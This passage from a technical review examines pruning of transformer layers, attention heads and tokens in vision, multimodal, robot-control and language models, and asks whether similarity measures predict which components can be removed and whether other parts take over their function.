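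Suppressing the most harmful head raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Lin and colleagues multiplied the head's attention to image tokens by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so the head could still pass on some information from the image. For example, if a token's attention weights were originally 0.2 for the class token and a total of 0.8 for the image tokens, they would become about 0.71 and 0.29.

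The best of 144 results is bound to be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When Lin and colleagues suppressed all the heads that had seemed harmful individually, recall on a separate test set rose from 81.1% to 82.6%. On the original validation set, the joint gain was 2.6 points, while the five best individual gains alone add up to 4.6. Either the heads' harmful effects overlapped or luck had inflated the individual gains.

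The change in average score alone can't distinguish a harmful head from a redundant one. Suppose that suppressing a head fixes 42 of 1,000 answers and spoils 30. Accuracy rises by 1.2 points, but 72 answers change. If it fixes 36 and spoils 36, accuracy stays the same, but 72 answers still change, so the rest of the model hasn't compensated for the head's loss. Suppressing a head with a true backup would leave nearly all the answers unchanged. Studies of pruning would be more informative if they reported how many answers change as well as the new average.

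Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. Lin and colleagues used a search algorithm to find better combinations of heads to suppress. It maximised the average of

(similarity of the caption to its own image) − (similarity to the most similar wrong image)

on 1,000 image-text pairs. On ReCoS, another retrieval test, the share of captions with the right image in first place rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images. For non-natural images it fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. Some of the suppressed heads were apparently useful for the second kind of image. Madasu and colleagues' results vary by task as well. In their LAION version of L-14, removing the high-scoring heads raised accuracy on a test of pet breeds from 54.1% to 56.1%, although the same removal lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

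### Deleting layers from generative models

In generative models, most work on depth pruning removes layers from the language model, which has most of the parameters. Methods developed for text don't transfer well. *Short-LVLM* (Ma, Suo et al., 2025) deleted the same random layers from multimodal models and their text-only counterparts, using ten random selections for each pruning ratio. With 20% of the layers removed, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 65.8% of its performance on average, while the text-only Qwen kept 85.1%. LLaVA-1.5 and its counterpart Vicuna showed a similar pattern.

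Ma and colleagues attribute this to larger gaps between the features of different layers. They found that the layers of the multimodal LLaVA-1.5-7B resembled one another less than Vicuna's did, which would make it harder for a layer to work with the output of one several layers earlier. But they tested the multimodal models on questions about images and the text models on language tasks, so part of the difference in sensitivity may come from the tests.

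The usual way of choosing layers to delete, by the cosine similarity between their input and output, also failed. When Ma and colleagues deleted the 20% of LLaVA's layers with the highest similarity, performance fell by about 30%, which was worse than deleting layers at random. This happened whether they calculated the similarity on text tokens or on image tokens, and using both helped only a little. An exhaustive search found much better layers to delete, so some layers were expendable, but cosine similarity didn't identify them.

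Their solution, Short-LVLM, first calculates cosine similarity on only the 10% of tokens that receive the most attention. It then modifies a nearby remaining layer to compensate for each deleted one. If W is that layer's weight matrix, the new matrix is

(I + VVᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and V contains the 64 directions that best describe the difference between the two layers' features. Anything along those directions counts double. With 30% of the layers removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over six tests fell only from 70.1 to 68.4. The 13B version went from 75.1 to 72.4 with 40% removed. Performance collapsed when they removed more than half.

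The modification uses 1,000 examples to compensate for the missing layers, so a version without either improvement is more informative about duplication. With 30% of the layers removed, this version scored 60.1 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with 64.3 for the intact model. The loss was much smaller than in the earlier experiment, probably because Ma and colleagues now deleted layers only from the second half of the network. Many late layers of the language model seem to contribute little to these tests.

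### Whole layers compared with heads and neurons

If most of the redundancy lay between layers, deleting whole layers should do less damage than thinning every layer. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, compared these two methods in three models. They used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove, and chose heads and MLP neurons by estimating how much the error would change without them. The table gives the share of performance each model kept on average over nine tests, before any retraining.

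| Model | Pruning ratio | Whole layers removed | Heads and neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| | 30% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| | 45% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 15% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| | 30% | 57.4% | 73.7% |
| | 45% | 34.2% | 40.5% |
| Bunny-3B | 15% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| | 30% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| | 45% | 46.0% | 47.4% |

Thinning the layers worked better than deleting them in every case up to 30% pruning. Huang and colleagues suggest that deleting a layer gives the next one inputs unlike those it was trained on and leaves fewer steps for reasoning. The two methods also use different criteria for choosing what to remove, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Block Influence may have selected the wrong layers, as cosine similarity did in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

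The averages obscure large differences between tasks. Removing 30% of LLaVA's layers lowered its score only from 87.0 to 86.4 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. Its score on questions about documents fell from 28.1 to 14.6. Oddly, removing only 15% of the layers lowered the POPE score more, to 78.7. The layers removed at 15% were presumably also removed at 30%, since both deletions follow the same ranking. A layer that was kept at 15% may therefore have become harmful without its neighbours, so that removing it too improved the score.

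Huang and colleagues removed heads and neurons from LLaVA, then ran it on the same tests with and without the images to find out which abilities suffer first. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much the model gains from seeing the image.

| Pruning ratio | Score with images | Score with text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.7 | 40.3 | 13.4 |
| 15% | 48.8 | 38.9 | 9.9 |
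| 30% | 42.9 | 36.1 | 6.8 |
| 45% | 17.4 | 17.4 | 0.1 |

At 15% pruning, the score with images dropped by 9.1%. Huang and colleagues report a drop of 1.07% for text alone, but their averages imply about 3.5%. Either way, mild pruning mainly harms the use of the image. The results at 45% are less meaningful, because the model has lost most of its abilities by then.

Much of the damage from light pruning is easy to repair. With 15% pruned, all three models recovered more than 95% of their original performance after retraining only the projector, the small component that converts image features into tokens for the language model. In LLaVA, the projector has about 0.01 billion parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the language model, and it acts before any of the language model's layers. The recovery suggests that the pruned language model kept most of its abilities but needed image tokens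 that suited it better. Because retraining changed how the image entered the model, the removed information need not have been duplicated elsewhere. After retraining, removing whole layers worked slightly better than thinning them at pruning ratios up to 30%.

### Layers that only some tasks need

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, show that redundancy depends on the task. They ranked the layers of Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, separately for mathematical and non-mathematical prompts about images. They then removed 10%, 25% or 40% of the layers, always keeping the first and last, and fine-tuned the pruned models.

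When 25% of the 4B model's layers were removed according to the maths ranking, accuracy on school science questions (ScienceQA) fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, but accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 73.5% to 25.7%. Someone who tested only on ScienceQA would conclude that the deleted layers were redundant.

The separate rankings protected mathematics less well than expected. At 25%, the non-maths ranking preserved more mathematical ability than the maths ranking in both models and on both maths tests. In the 4B model at 10%, random deletion preserved more mathematical ability than any of the domain-based rankings, and a ranking by CKA preserved the most. The maths ranking had a clear advantage in the 2B model at 10%, where accuracy on photographed homework was 28.2%, compared with 17.1% after random deletion and 40.5% before any deletion.

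At 40% pruning, the best method for mathematics in the 4B model was Interlace, which avoids deleting long runs of adjacent layers. Its accuracy on competition problems was 19.5%, compared with 13.7% for the next best method. This could mean that neighbouring layers back each other up, because Interlace leaves some neighbours of the deleted layers in place. Or several small gaps may simply disturb the inputs to later layers less than one large gap. Interlace had no such advantage in the 2B model.

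Khaki and colleagues compare the pruned, fine-tuned models with an intact model that had no fine-tuning, so the losses they report combine the effects of pruning and fine-tuning. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, every version of the 4B model fell from 84% to about 35% or less. Most of this drop seems to come from fine-tuning on other kinds of data, because the intact model also scored much lower after the same fine-tuning.

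*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) achieves the highest reported pruning ratios. It treats a layer's token vectors as points and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It then tracks the resulting groups and loops of tokens from layer to layer, and counts a layer as redundant if its structures persist through many others. LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6% of its performance at 50% sparsity, and VideoLLaMA2, a video model, kept 96.7% at 60%. Like other measures of the accumulated stream, this one can count information carried forward from earlier layers as repeated computation.

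These ratios are hard to reconcile with the collapse that Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues saw at around half. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as removing layers, but it may remove weights within layers instead, because they report exactly the same scores for their uniform baseline (86.0% and 91.0%) as for Wanda, which sets individual weights to zero. If so, their results are weak evidence of how many whole layers a model can lose.

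### Redundant tokens

A generative model can also save computation without removing any layers. Hartman and colleagues found that image tokens are often redundant in the early and late layers of the language model. The tokens can therefore skip the first few layers and join the text later (late entry), or leave before the last layers, which then process only text (early exit).

Late entry requires that the skipped layers hardly change the image tokens and that the image tokens hardly influence the text there, because later layers will still use both the image tokens and the text. Early exit requires only that the image tokens hardly influence the text in the remaining layers. The image tokens could change a great deal there without affecting the answer, since the model's output is text. Hartman and colleagues found that performance declined little when their conditions held and more when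 they didn't.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, has 32 language-model layers and turns an image into 576 tokens. With a 50-token question, removing the image tokens after layer 24 would cut the number of tokens in the last eight layers by 92%. All eight layers would still be needed to process the question and generate the answer. The image tokens may be dispensable because earlier layers have already copied the relevant information to the text tokens. In the zebra example, those layers would have copied information about the stripes from the tokens for the animal's flank to the question tokens. Deleting the layer that did this could still severely damage the model's performance.

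### Image and text versions of one concept

Multimodal models can represent the same concept in both an image version and a text version, a form of duplication that a purely visual network doesn't have. For example, CLIP's image encoder can represent stripes when given a photograph of a zebra, and its text encoder can do so when given the word "striped". These versions can't back each other up inside the encoders. The image encoder never receives the caption, so if it loses its representation of stripes, the text encoder can't supply one.

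The image and text versions of a concept can also look less alike than they are, because CLIP tends to place images and text in separate regions of the shared space. Suppose one coordinate represents stripes and another distinguishes images from text. A striped image might then be (1, 1) and the word "striped" (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0, although their stripe coordinates are equal. An SAE trained on both could learn one shared entry for stripes or one for each modality, depending partly on this offset.

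In 2025 Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on the shared image-text spaces of CLIP and three similar models. Most SAE entries responded mainly to one modality, but many of their directions were almost at right angles to the direction separating images from text, so they represented more than the type of input. To find related pairs, the researchers looked for entries with similar directions that were active on matching images and captions. They used the models' final output vectors and didn't compare layers. The SAE study of CLIP described earlier examined several layers, but it didn't match image concepts with text concepts across layers. So neither study shows whether an image concept in one layer has a text counterpart in another.

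Substitution is more plausible in a generative model, where image and text tokens pass through the same layers and can exchange information. If a user shows LLaVA a photograph and asks whether the zebra has stripes, the model can detect the stripes in the image tokens or rely on what it learned about the word "zebra" from text. If pruning destroys its ability to detect the stripes, it may still answer correctly using what it learned from text. Huang and colleagues' text-only results suggest that this could matter in practice, because LLaVA without images achieved 75% of its normal score, though lucky guesses account for part of that.

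The text version is only a partial backup, however, because it would also lead the model to answer "yes" for a zebra without stripes. A test of substitution would therefore need images that contradict what the words suggest. If the model still answers correctly about these images after losing a layer, it must be getting the information from the image.

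## How many layers can be removed, and does similarity predict which?

Some vision transformers keep nearly all their accuracy without a quarter of their layers, while others lose several points with the first layer removed. The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output predicts which layers are expendable better than chance in some of these networks, but hardly better in others. In robot-control and language models, some layers that seemed expendable by their similarity scores turned out to matter a great deal.

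### An idea from language models

ShortGPT, by Men and colleagues, deleted layers from language models based on the similarity between each layer's input and output. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Andrey Gromov and colleagues looked for the best run of consecutive layers to delete, then briefly fine-tuned what was left. LLM-Drop, by Shwai He and colleagues, scored attention and MLP sublayers separately. Such studies often found the removable layers in the middle and late parts of the network.

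Viespoli and Nanni applied LLM-Drop's method to five vision transformers. They passed 512 unlabelled photographs through each intact network, calculated the cosine similarity between every component's input and output, and deleted the components with the highest scores. They ranked the components only once, so the ranking can't reflect how one deletion changes the importance of the others. They compared four strategies:

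- Block Drop deletes whole layers.
- Attention Drop deletes attention sublayers and keeps every MLP.
- MLP Drop deletes MLP sublayers and keeps all the attention.
- Joint Layer Drop ranks all the sublayers together and deletes the highest-scoring ones of either kind.

### Deletion without retraining

Four of the five networks come with a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Viespoli and Nanni could measure the loss of accuracy without training anything. The table gives the percent accuracy of three of these four networks after Block Drop.

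| Whole layers removed | ViT-Base (12 layers) | DeiT-Base (12 layers) | DINOv2-Giant (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 72.2 | 86.5 |
| 6 | – | 38.5 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 85.7 |
| 12 | – | – | 81.1 |
| 16 | – | – | 65.1 |

DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its accuracy without 10 of its 40 layers. Its depth helps, since each deletion removes a smaller share of the network, but depth isn't the only factor. Without 30–33% of their layers, DINOv2 kept 94% of its accuracy, DeiT-Base 88% and ViT-Base only 4%. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture, but DeiT-Base tolerated about twice as many removals before it collapsed, so something about its training must have made it more robust. ViT-Base was pretrained on a larger image collection, while DeiT-Base was trained on ImageNet-1K alone, with strong regularisation and heavily altered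 copies of the training images.

The published scores also show which layers DINOv2 could do without. The ten highest-scoring layers are the 3rd to the 11th and the 39th. Nine of these are early layers, which doesn't fit the idea that pruning mainly removes deep layers that repeat one another. DINOv2's deeper layers may be equally expendable, but the result without retraining isn't evidence of that.

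Deleting sublayers from DINOv2 did more damage than deleting whole layers, even though it removes less of the network. The model kept 83.7% of its accuracy without ten attention sublayers and 89.5% without ten MLP sublayers. The ten attention sublayers with the highest similarity scores are those of the last ten layers. Removing them reduced accuracy by about ten times as much as removing ten whole layers, although their higher average similarity (0.990, compared with 0.981) suggested they would be safer to remove. One possible reason is that tokens can't exchange information in the last quarter of the network without its attention sublayers.

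In DINOv2's early layers, the MLP sublayer largely reverses the attention sublayer's change to the vectors' direction. In the 7th layer, for example, the similarity between input and output is 0.48 for the attention sublayer and 0.45 for the MLP, but 0.98 for the whole layer. Deleting the whole layer removes both changes, whereas deleting one sublayer would leave the other's change uncorrected, so a layer can be expendable even if neither sublayer is.

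SwinV2-Base, which has 24 layers in four stages of decreasing resolution, behaved differently. It kept 96.2% of its accuracy without eight attention sublayers, but began to lose accuracy once only a few whole layers were removed. Joint Layer Drop worked best, with 71.7% accuracy after 16 sublayers were removed, compared with 84.7% for the intact model.

These patterns differ from those He and colleagues reported for language models, where attention sublayers were consistently more expendable than MLPs and deleting whole layers was among the most harmful strategies. In vision models, the more expendable kind of sublayer depended on the network. Attention came first for removal in the joint ranking for DINOv2 and SwinV2, but MLPs came first for ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, 11 of the 12 MLPs ranked ahead of every attention sublayer.

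### Retraining only the classifier

People often keep a pretrained vision network fixed and train a new classifier on its output for their own task. Viespoli and Nanni did this with their pruned networks on 12 datasets, including images of plankton, tree bark and the larynx. They trained a linear classifier for five epochs (passes through the training data). Because the network's layers stayed fixed, they couldn't relearn anything that pruning had removed, but the classifier could learn to use their altered output.

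This made a large difference to ViT-Base. With four layers removed, its accuracy on ImageNet with the original classifier was 3.3%, but its average accuracy over the 12 datasets with new classifiers fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The new tasks are easier in one respect, as none has more than 44 classes, but the remaining layers evidently still produced useful information despite the collapse on ImageNet. With eight layers removed, the average fell to 65.6%.

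Removing eight layers from DINOv2 produced an estimated change of 0.01 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.94 to +0.61. Viespoli and Nanni call the pruned model equivalent to the intact one because the whole interval lies within 2 points of zero. With 12 layers removed, the interval ran from −3.58 to +1.43, so they couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Joint Layer Drop went furthest, removing half of DINOv2's 80 sublayers while keeping 98.0% of the model's accuracy on the median dataset.

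Some pruned networks beat the intact ones. Removing eight MLP sublayers raised DINOv2's average from 82.0% to 87.5%, but much of the gain came from ColorBG, a collection of 300 breast-tissue images. There the intact model's classifier assigned every image to the same class, which was correct 41.7% of the time. When Viespoli and Nanni trained that classifier for 20 epochs and included the validation images, it reached 91.7%. Pruning seems to have made the classifier easier to train in a short run here, without necessarily improving the network's features.

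The exception was the 24-layer DINOv3 that Viespoli and Nanni tested, which became significantly worse under every strategy at 4, 8 and 12 removals. Its average fell from 84.9% to 77.2% without four whole layers and to 57.1% without eight. Joint Layer Drop did the least damage, with an average of 81.0% after eight sublayer removals. This DINOv3 was trained to imitate a teacher model with about 7 billion parameters. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that compressing such a large teacher into a smaller network leaves little spare capacity, but they had only one such model, so this remains a hypothesis.

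DINOv3 is also evidence against using similarity as a guide, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model's published scores are hard to reconcile with one another. The four attention sublayers with the highest scores all scored at least 0.996, yet removing them lowered the average to 67.6%. In the last layer, however, the attention and MLP sublayers score 0.997 and 0.999, while the whole layer scores 0.135. The sublayer scores imply turns of only a few degrees each, which can't add up to the turn of around 80 degrees implied by the whole layer's score. At least one of these scores therefore probably measures something other than the formula describes.

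### Similarity compared with random removal

A pruned network that still works doesn't show that the ranking was useful, because other deletions might have done as little harm. To test the ranking itself, Viespoli and Nanni took ten combinations of network, strategy and number of removals, and compared each with the removal of the same number of components at random. They used five datasets, made three random draws per combination, and trained a new classifier every time. The similarity ranking gave higher accuracy in 37 of 46 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. The advantage varied a lot between networks:

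| Network | Comparisons | Ranking better | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 10 | 10 | 9.1 points |
| SwinV2-Base | 14 | 13 | 7.5 points |
| DINOv2-Giant | 22 | 14 | 2.1 points |

In ViT-Base and SwinV2, similarity varies widely across depth, so pruning by similarity rank can avoid the layers that change the stream most. All of DINOv2's layers score at least 0.93, so the ranking barely distinguishes them. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that almost any moderate selection of DINOv2's components can be removed, and that the number removed matters more than which ones.

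Even the small advantage in DINOv2 depends on one dataset. On Pest, a collection of insect photographs, the ranking beat random removal by 9 to 14 points. Without Pest, the average advantage is 0.2 points. Accuracy on Pest moves in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the validation set had only about 40 images. Random removal also did slightly better than the ranking on both datasets where Viespoli and Nanni tested removing 16 whole layers.

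Four of the 50 planned comparisons are missing because the search for removable components stopped on a dataset once similarity-guided removal had lowered performance by more than 5 points. The missing comparisons would have removed more components where the similarity ranking had already done badly, so the overall result may slightly overstate how well the ranking works. This can't explain the ranking's clear advantage in ViT-Base, where no comparisons are missing.

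A score that is useful within a network can be meaningless for comparing networks. Block Drop removed four layers each from ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. The removed layers scored between 0.87 and 0.88 in ViT-Base and between 0.87 and 0.90 in DeiT-Base, but ViT-Base's accuracy was then 3.3% and DeiT-Base's was 72.2%. The layers' positions may partly explain the difference, since ViT-Base lost four consecutive layers (7 to 10), while DeiT-Base lost layers 3, 4, 10 and 12. But DINOv2 did well without nine consecutive layers.

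### Early layers in models of 3D scenes

The most complete data on which layers can be removed comes from the VGGT family of 3D-reconstruction transformers. Each model has an image encoder followed by a stack of 36 or 48 layers that combines the views. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* tests the effect of bypassing every possible run of consecutive layers in that stack, a total of 3,018 deletions across three models. It measures errors in camera position and 3D shape on two indoor and two outdoor datasets.

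All three models had two regions that tolerated deletion, a broad one among the early layers and a narrower one near the end. The early region could lose long runs of layers, while the late region was more sensitive to the number of consecutive layers removed. Deleting the layers between them consistently did more damage. The best candidates for removal were therefore mostly early layers, as in DINOv2.

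Similarity predicted the damage well in this study. For every run of layers, the researchers compared the activations entering and leaving it. In VGGT-Ω, the newest of the three models, cosine similarity and CKA both had correlations of about 0.9 with the measured damage. But the runs ranged from a single layer to the whole stack, and longer runs should both change the activations more and do more damage when removed. Choosing among runs of the same length is therefore harder than the correlation over all lengths suggests.

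A better test is whether similarity selects good deletions when the number of layers to remove is fixed. CKA did fairly well on this test. In two of the models, its deletions were almost as good as those chosen by measured damage. In the original VGGT, they were worse once more than 16 layers had been removed. For this family at least, similarity is a reasonable substitute for testing every deletion, and it takes much less computation.

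The study also includes something close to the double-deletion test for backups. Deleting a run of layers from each region did about as much damage as the two separate deletions combined. The model's damage scores for a second deletion also hardly changed after the first, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the scores before and after. This is good evidence that the two regions mostly don't back each other up.

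Redundant copies within the early layers are also unlikely to explain why the model tolerates the longest deletions, because those deletions remove the supposed copies together. The researchers left the image encoder intact, so it may already have supplied most of what the early layers contribute. Later layers might also compensate for the deleted ones. The deletion results alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

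After deleting layers, the researchers fitted linear maps on 100 scenes to correct the mismatch between the remaining layers. With these maps, the models could lose up to 44% of the layers in the stack and stay about as accurate as the intact versions. Because the maps partly replace what the missing layers did, this figure isn't directly comparable with the 25% that DINOv2 lost without correction.

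### Measuring a layer's effect directly

A more direct way to find expendable layers is to bypass each one and see how the output changes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPruner*, did this for three models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Their score for layer i is

d_i = average over inputs x of ‖a(x) − a_i(x)‖

where a(x) is the list of actions that the intact model produces and a_i(x) is the list it produces with layer i bypassed. A small d_i means that the model acts almost the same without the layer. Calculating all the scores takes one pass of a few test inputs through the intact model and another for each bypassed layer.

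In StarVLA, one of the three models, one layer had the highest CKA between its input and output, 0.9986, and so ranked first for deletion. But that layer strongly affected the actions, and deleting it brought the robot's success rate below 90%. In FastWAM, another of the models, the first layer had a CKA of 0.9995 and also strongly affected the actions.

Lin and colleagues then compared the two ways of choosing which layers to remove, without retraining the models afterwards. With eight of 32 layers removed from OpenVLA-OFT, the third model, the robot completed 72.0% of a set of long tasks when they chose the layers by d_i, 44.0% when they used CKA, and none when they chose at random. In FastWAM, on a different set of tasks, the success rates were 53.0% with d_i, 0% with CKA and 35.0% with random selection.

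Each random figure comes from a single selection, so it is weak evidence of what random removal does on average. CKA did better than d_i when fewer layers were removed, allowing one more deletion on the same long tasks before success fell below 90%. But the results at eight deletions are a clear reason not to rely on CKA for deeper pruning.

As in Gemma-3-12B, the size of a change where it occurs can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Lin and colleagues also measured how much each bypass changed the final activations, from which the model computes its actions. Among bypasses with the same initial change, those that changed the final activations more changed the actions more, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.86. When they held the final change constant, the size of the initial change was a much weaker predictor of the change in actions.

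They also bypassed layers in pairs. In 94–99% of the pairs, the change in the actions was smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. Unrelated effects would also produce this result, so it doesn't establish that the layers overlap. For example, if bypassing one layer changes the actions by 3 and bypassing another changes them by 4 at right angles, the joint change is 5, not 7. If the layers backed each other up, the joint change would tend to be larger than the sum.

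Viespoli and Nanni made a similar comparison for vision transformers using TOAST, a method by Irene Cannistraci and colleagues that replaces a run of consecutive layers with one linear map. They chose the run either by how closely the map reproduced the layers' output or by how accurate the shortened network was on 2,000 training images. Choosing by accuracy instead of closeness of output raised the network's accuracy from 13.6% to 74.4% with 16 layers of DINOv2 replaced, and from 14.1% to 58.8% with four layers of DeiT-Base replaced.

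Reproduction error and cosine similarity are different measures, but both are computed from the layers' activations, not from the model's final answers. Ranking layers by cosine similarity did better than TOAST's reproduction error in these two cases, with 65.1% for DINOv2 and 72.2% for DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base it also did better than choosing layers by accuracy, perhaps because it could pick layers that weren't next to each other.

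### Damage that retraining repairs

Measuring the immediate damage is a good way to choose which layers to remove from a network that won't be trained further, but it is much less reliable if training follows. *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* compares two ways of pruning DeiT-Small, a smaller relative of DeiT-Base: removing one attention sublayer, or removing one activation function, the non-linear step between the two linear maps of an MLP. The network usually lost less than 5% of its accuracy when an attention sublayer was removed, but removing an activation function usually reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the two kinds of pruned network had similar accuracy.

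To account for this, the paper's method first decides how many components of each kind to remove by predicting the network's accuracy after fine-tuning. It then ranks attention sublayers and activation functions separately, because their training signals differ too much in size to compare fairly. Removing an MLP's activation function allows its two linear maps to be merged into one, which makes the network faster. DeiT-Base ran 1.58 times as fast after pruning and fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy. Because the network was retrained, this result is only weak evidence of duplicates.

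The robot models also recovered from large drops in performance. Lin and colleagues removed two different sets of eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT. Before retraining, the robot completed 85.8% of its tasks with the first set missing and 13.8% with the second. After they retrained the action-producing parts of the model and a small adapter where the layers had been, the success rates were 91.6% and 92.8%. Lin and colleagues present this as a reversal of the ranking, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the 72-point gap disappeared.

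Lin and colleagues removed 28 of the model's 32 layers for the task set that tolerated pruning best. After retraining, the model succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% before pruning. For the other three sets, they removed eight layers. The number of removable layers therefore depended on the task as well as the model, even with retraining.

### How much layers depend on each other

Deleting a layer also changes the updates that later layers make. Kim and Lim studied this effect in seven language models using their interaction term δ, the part of a later layer's update that depends on an earlier layer being present. The coordination of a pair of layers is the length of δ divided by the length of the later layer's actual update.

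Suppose the later layer writes (4, 0) when the earlier one is present and (1, 0) when it is missing. The interaction term is (3, 0) and the coordination is 0.75. If the later layer wrote (4, 0) in both cases, the coordination would be 0.

The models' predictions depend on the interaction term. When Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the later of two neighbouring layers, perplexity rose to between 2.3 and 218 times its normal value across the models. Subtracting a random vector of the same length raised perplexity less in every model, to between 1.2 and 18.6 times normal. They also found that subtracting interactions among three to six layers raised perplexity more than subtracting random vectors.

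Pairs of layers with a high CKA tended to have low coordination, but the relationship was loose, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. Kim and Lim then deleted runs of two, three or four consecutive layers and measured the damage. In six of the seven models, CKA predicted the damage fairly well, and deleting runs with a higher CKA did less damage (correlations between −0.44 and −0.81). The exception was Amber-7B, with correlations of +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07. The table gives Amber's perplexity after each deletion. Lower is better, and the intact model had a perplexity of 11.0.

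| Layers removed | Run with highest CKA | Run with lowest CKA | Run with lowest coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 40.7 |

At every run length, removing the layers that CKA ranked as safest did more damage than removing those it ranked as riskiest. Coordination did better overall in Amber, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.57, but for runs of three and four layers, there was a less damaging deletion than the one it ranked as safest. Even the least damaging of these deletions more than doubled the model's perplexity, so none of the runs was strictly redundant.

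Coordination can also be a poor guide to which layers can be removed, because a layer can be essential even if it has little effect on its neighbour's update. In Pythia-1B, deleting the two neighbouring layers with the lowest coordination, which were near the start of the network, raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Deleting the pair with the highest coordination raised it only to 90.6. In this case, CKA correctly gave the early pair the lowest score of all.

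In the six models other than Amber, CKA was usually the better predictor for runs of two layers, and coordination was usually better for runs of four. CKA can still be useful despite the reversal in one of the seven models, but a researcher could not have identified Amber as the exception from the scores alone.

### Different calibration, different layers

The choice of layers to remove also depends on the calibration, meaning the data and objective used to judge them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested this in three language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They searched for the seven or nine layers whose removal did the least harm, measured either by perplexity on ordinary web text or by how strongly the model favoured the right answers to commonsense questions. They tried seven search methods with each measure, from a single ranking of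 the layers to evolutionary search.

The searches mostly selected runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and late parts of the network when the standard was perplexity, and more spread-out layers when it was the commonsense questions. So within the same model, a layer can be expendable by one standard but not by the other.

Two deletions can score almost the same on reasoning tests but differ greatly in perplexity. The same search method was used twice to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, once with perplexity as the standard and once with the commonsense questions. The model averaged 61.1% on six reasoning tests after the first deletion and 61.0% after the second, compared with 74.1% when intact. But its average perplexity on three collections of text was 23 after the first deletion and 994 after the second, compared with 16 when intact.

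Kim and colleagues changed the data and the objective together, so their results can't show which matters more. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed. Changing the calibration affected perplexity far more than changing the search method did. On reasoning, however, changing the calibration shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5.

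In vision networks, the choice of photographs used to calculate similarity can change which layers are removed, even between samples from the same source. Viespoli and Nanni normally used ImageNet training pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. When they used 500 ordinary ImageNet training pictures instead, ViT-Base's accuracy with two layers removed rose from 59.6% to 66.6%. DINOv2's accuracy with 12 layers removed rose from 81.1% to 84.7%, but DeiT-Base's with five removed fell from 67.8% to 54.4%.

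The VGGT models were more consistent. Their two removable regions of layers were the same for indoor and outdoor scenes, and whether error was measured in camera position or 3D shape. Deletions the researchers chose using two of the datasets also worked well on the other two. But all four datasets test the same kind of 3D reconstruction, so they don't show whether the same layers could be removed for a different task.

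## When one part is removed, does another take over its function?

A network may still work without one of its layers because another component takes over that layer's function, or because the layer never did much. Ablation can help distinguish these cases. It replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on another input. The network isn't retrained, so any compensation, called self-repair, comes from the rest of the network in the same forward pass. Most of these experiments are on language models. Self-repair experiments on vision transformers seem to be rare, and the few that exist are less direct.

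### Two kinds of backup

Some backups are already active before another part is removed. Suppose a classifier needs 3 units of stripe signal to recognise a zebra, and layers 3 and 8 independently contribute 5 and 4 units. Either contribution is enough, so the network still recognises the zebra after one of these layers is removed, even though the other layer's output hasn't changed.

Other backups become active only after the loss. For example, layer 8 might write nothing while layer 3's stripe signal is in the residual stream, but write 4 units when that signal is missing. Only a change like this counts as self-repair. Methods that count duplicate concepts label components by their activity in the intact network, so they would probably miss such a backup.

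### Removing two parts together

Joint ablation, such as deleting the two stripe-writing layers together, can detect both kinds of backup. Suppose that removing A or B alone lowers some measure of performance by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 2.0. Removing B once A is gone therefore lowers it by 1.9.

| Relationship | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss divided by sum |
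|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Independent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Both needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, A might detect stripes and B might copy that information to the class token. Removing either one keeps the information from reaching the class token, so removing the other as well does no further harm. The loss from removing both is then less than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, whereas it would be greater than the sum if A and B were backups for each other.

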